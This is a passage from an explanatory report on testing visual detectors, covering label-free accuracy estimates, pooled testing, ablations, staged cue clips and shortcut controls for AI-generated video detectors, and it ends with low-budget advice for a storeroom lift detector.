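To get enough labelled sets for the fourth step, Yang and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of nine public collections of vehicle images, for instance by changing the brightness or rotating the images. They tested the method on a tenth collection and repeated the process until each of the ten had been the test collection.

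The estimates were off by an average of 2.25 points. The true scores ranged from 25.2 to 41.2, and guessing the average of the other nine collections would have been off by 5.0 points. The method is clearly better than that guess, but four of the five older methods that Yang and colleagues adapted for comparison were worse. For pedestrians, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the same kind of guess.

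The method works only if the line fitted to altered images also holds for a new place. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, tested this with the same type of detector and the same ten collections. With alterations like those Yang and colleagues used, the error was 3.1 points. When Yoo and colleagues fitted the line to images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage, the error rose to 13.5 points, although the test images were unaltered both times. Their own method, which also uses the overlapping boxes that a detector normally discards, had errors of 3.0 and 6.6 points. Both methods could therefore do worse than the simple guess, and a tester without labels could not tell when this had happened.

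The stability score may also fail when a detector misses nearly everything. Yang and colleagues found that the score was strongly related to mean average precision when the latter was above about 15, but warn that this may not hold at 1 or 2, because there are too few boxes to compare. A detector like the UP-Fall model, which almost stopped reporting falls, would be in this position.

Stable boxes can also be wrong, since a detector that always mistakes a phone for a gun may put its box in the same place every time. Yoo and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower when low-confidence boxes closely matched the discarded boxes around them, probably because the detector was repeating the same mistake. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) has the same weakness because it compares two detectors by how little their boxes move after harmless changes to the image.

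Labelling a small sample is often a better use of time. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (Anirudh and Turaga, 2014) estimated a detector's errors by having a person check only 5% to 10% of the data. To estimate how many objects the detector missed, it used pooled testing, a method from the study of disease that checks groups instead of individuals. Suppose a reviewer looks at unflagged images in groups of 20 and finds no missed object in 82% of the groups. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, the detector missed something in about 1% of those images. This saves time only if the reviewer can check 20 small pictures at a glance.

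### Removing a component or sweeping a setting

One way to find out why a detector fails is to remove a component and rerun the detector on the same footage. In the bedroom test of Gemini, removing one instruction raised the number of visible falls it found from four of nine to all nine. The images were the same, so poor picture quality cannot explain the five misses.

Rashidi ran each of the four touch detectors alone, which tests whether one is enough by itself. Removing one and keeping the other three would test whether the system needs it. Going by the published shares, removing the skin filter would reduce the median on the public clips from 57 points per frame to about 3, although the landmark model would still produce dozens on two of them. (Removal can also mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.)

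Trying a range of values for one setting while holding everything else fixed can rule out a bad choice of that setting as the cause of a failure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used average precision, which covers all thresholds, to rule out the threshold as the cause of their detectors' failure in the dark.

A flat result, such as Rashidi's for the merging distance, is harder to interpret. A simple check is to also test an absurd value, such as a merging distance larger than the picture. All the points in a frame would then merge into one, so the scores should change. If they don't, a programming mistake is probably the reason.

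### Filming the cue without the event

Staging is a good way to separate a cue from an event because an actor can produce either one alone, though it is unreliable for estimating how a detector will perform in ordinary use. The table shows what two programs would report if someone filmed 50 clips of each kind in the storeroom. One program detects lifts perfectly, and the other reports every raised arm.

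| Clips | Reports from a perfect lift detector | Reports from a raised-arm detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lift with a raised arm | 50 | 50 |
| Lift with a low arm | 50 | 0 |
| Raised arm, no lift | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A test with only the first and last kinds of clip cannot distinguish the two programs. If a real detector stays silent when people raise their arms without lifting anything, the tester can conclude that a raised arm alone does not trigger it. The detector may still rely on a different cue, such as someone standing close to the shelf.

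Swapping backgrounds tests whether a detector depends on the room. The CMDFall model had an F1 score of zero on OCCU, another staged collection, but the two collections differ in rooms, cameras and ways of falling. Pasting CMDFall's performers into OCCU's rooms would change only the room. If the model still found the falls, the room would not explain the score, and the tester could check the camera angle and the acting next.

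Cutting people out of a video can leave visible edges, which alone might change the detector's score. A fair test therefore also pastes the performers into a different shot of their original room. Both versions then have cut edges, so any difference between their scores comes from the background.

### Six controls for detectors of AI-generated video

One example of such tests comes from work on detectors of AI-generated video, which classify whole clips as real or generated. The test collections usually take their real clips from only one or two sources, so a detector can score well by recognising the source. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of controls called VidAudit.

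The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated clip higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the results come from a June 2026 version of the work, and the first comes from a later version.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode all clips with the same settings | The detector responds to the file's format | ReStraV, a published detector, fell from 0.85 to 0.60 |
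| Use the same number of frames from each clip | It responds to clip length | A classifier using only frame counts fell from 0.998 to 0.529 |
| Try to tell two real collections apart | Its features reveal the source | Features from CLIP, a general image model, scored 0.77 on this and 0.85 on real against generated |
| Fit the same simple classifier to every detector's features | The final classifier does the work, not the features | D3, another detector, fell from 0.887 to 0.557 |
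| Repeat with new random splits and calculate intervals | The score is luck | The standard deviation for a motion-based detector was at most 0.005 |
| Repeat on a second benchmark | The result is peculiar to one benchmark | The motion-based detector fell from 0.83 to 0.60, and ReStraV from 0.93 to 0.68 |

The classifier in the second row used no image content. On GenVidBench, the main benchmark, the typical real clip had 250 frames and the typical generated one had 16, so clip length alone was almost enough to separate them.

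The small variation in the fifth row shows only that the result is stable across random splits. When Cakiroglu and colleagues resampled the seven video generators instead, the interval for the motion-based detector ran from 0.76 to 0.89. As with frames and clips, the relevant variation for a new generator is the variation between generators.

The controls at first missed a problem with ReStraV because it had not been run on the controlled clips. The June version certified ReStraV because it scored 0.93 on the clips as the benchmark supplied them, far above the 0.59 that its features reached in telling two real collections apart. But ReStraV repeats frames when a clip is very short or has a low frame rate, which was common only among the generated clips. Re-encoding at eight frames a second made it repeat frames in the real clips too, and its score fell to 0.60.

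Cakiroglu and colleagues are also more cautious about the third control in the later version. In June, they concluded that most of CLIP's success came from recognising the source. They now describe the comparison between real collections as a reference level, because features can reveal a source even if the detector does not use it. Another test supports this caution, in which they compared each generated clip in the second benchmark with the real clip it was made from. This lowered no detector's score by more than 0.031 for any generator, so differences in what the clips show cannot explain much of the scores on that benchmark.

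A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold. One set of motion features had an AUC of 0.88 but found only 3% of the generated clips when the threshold allowed one false alarm per 1,000 real clips. A threshold set on one collection may also produce more false alarms on another. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the real clips in one benchmark, several detectors flagged at least 15% of the real clips in another collection, and one flagged all of them. Resetting the thresholds on real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer generated clips.

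Cakiroglu and colleagues also looked for six such checks in 20 papers on the subject. No paper applied all six, and none fully tested whether its real sources could be told apart. They did not choose the papers systematically, but they included every published method and benchmark they used.

### Where to start with little money

The storeroom owner could first compare the program's reports with the dispatch book. If the program reports 2,450 lifts in a week and the book lists 50 parcels, precision is at most about 2%, which is enough to reject the program without watching any video. If the program reported 60 lifts, that would justify only further testing.

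The next step is to record a few hours in which staff work in the room but take nothing off the shelves. Every detection is then a false alarm, so the footage needs no labels, and the owner can use it to choose a threshold. Six hours without a false alarm would rule out an average of more than one every two hours during that kind of work. Recording the empty room at night is easier, but it tests only for problems such as noise and changing light.

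Staff could then act out 30 lifts in different ways and raise their arms 30 times without a lift. If the program misses most of the lifts, the owner can reject it. If it finds them all and ignores the raised arms, it can detect lifts from that camera without reporting every raised arm, but it may still miss lifts by people who are not acting.

If the program passes, the owner can run it for several weeks and check 100 of its reports, chosen at random from different days. If 60 are correct, precision in that room is probably between 50% and 70%, as long as the reports are of separate incidents. Any parcel in the dispatch book without a matching report is a possible miss.

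Removing components and testing a range of settings can wait until a detector fails, since these tests help someone repair it rather than decide whether to install it. Estimating accuracy from box stability requires labelled collections and hundreds of altered image sets. This method makes more sense for a company with many cameras, which could use the estimates to choose which camera's footage to label next.

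None of these results would justify installing the program in other storerooms. For that, the owner would need labelled footage from several other rooms.
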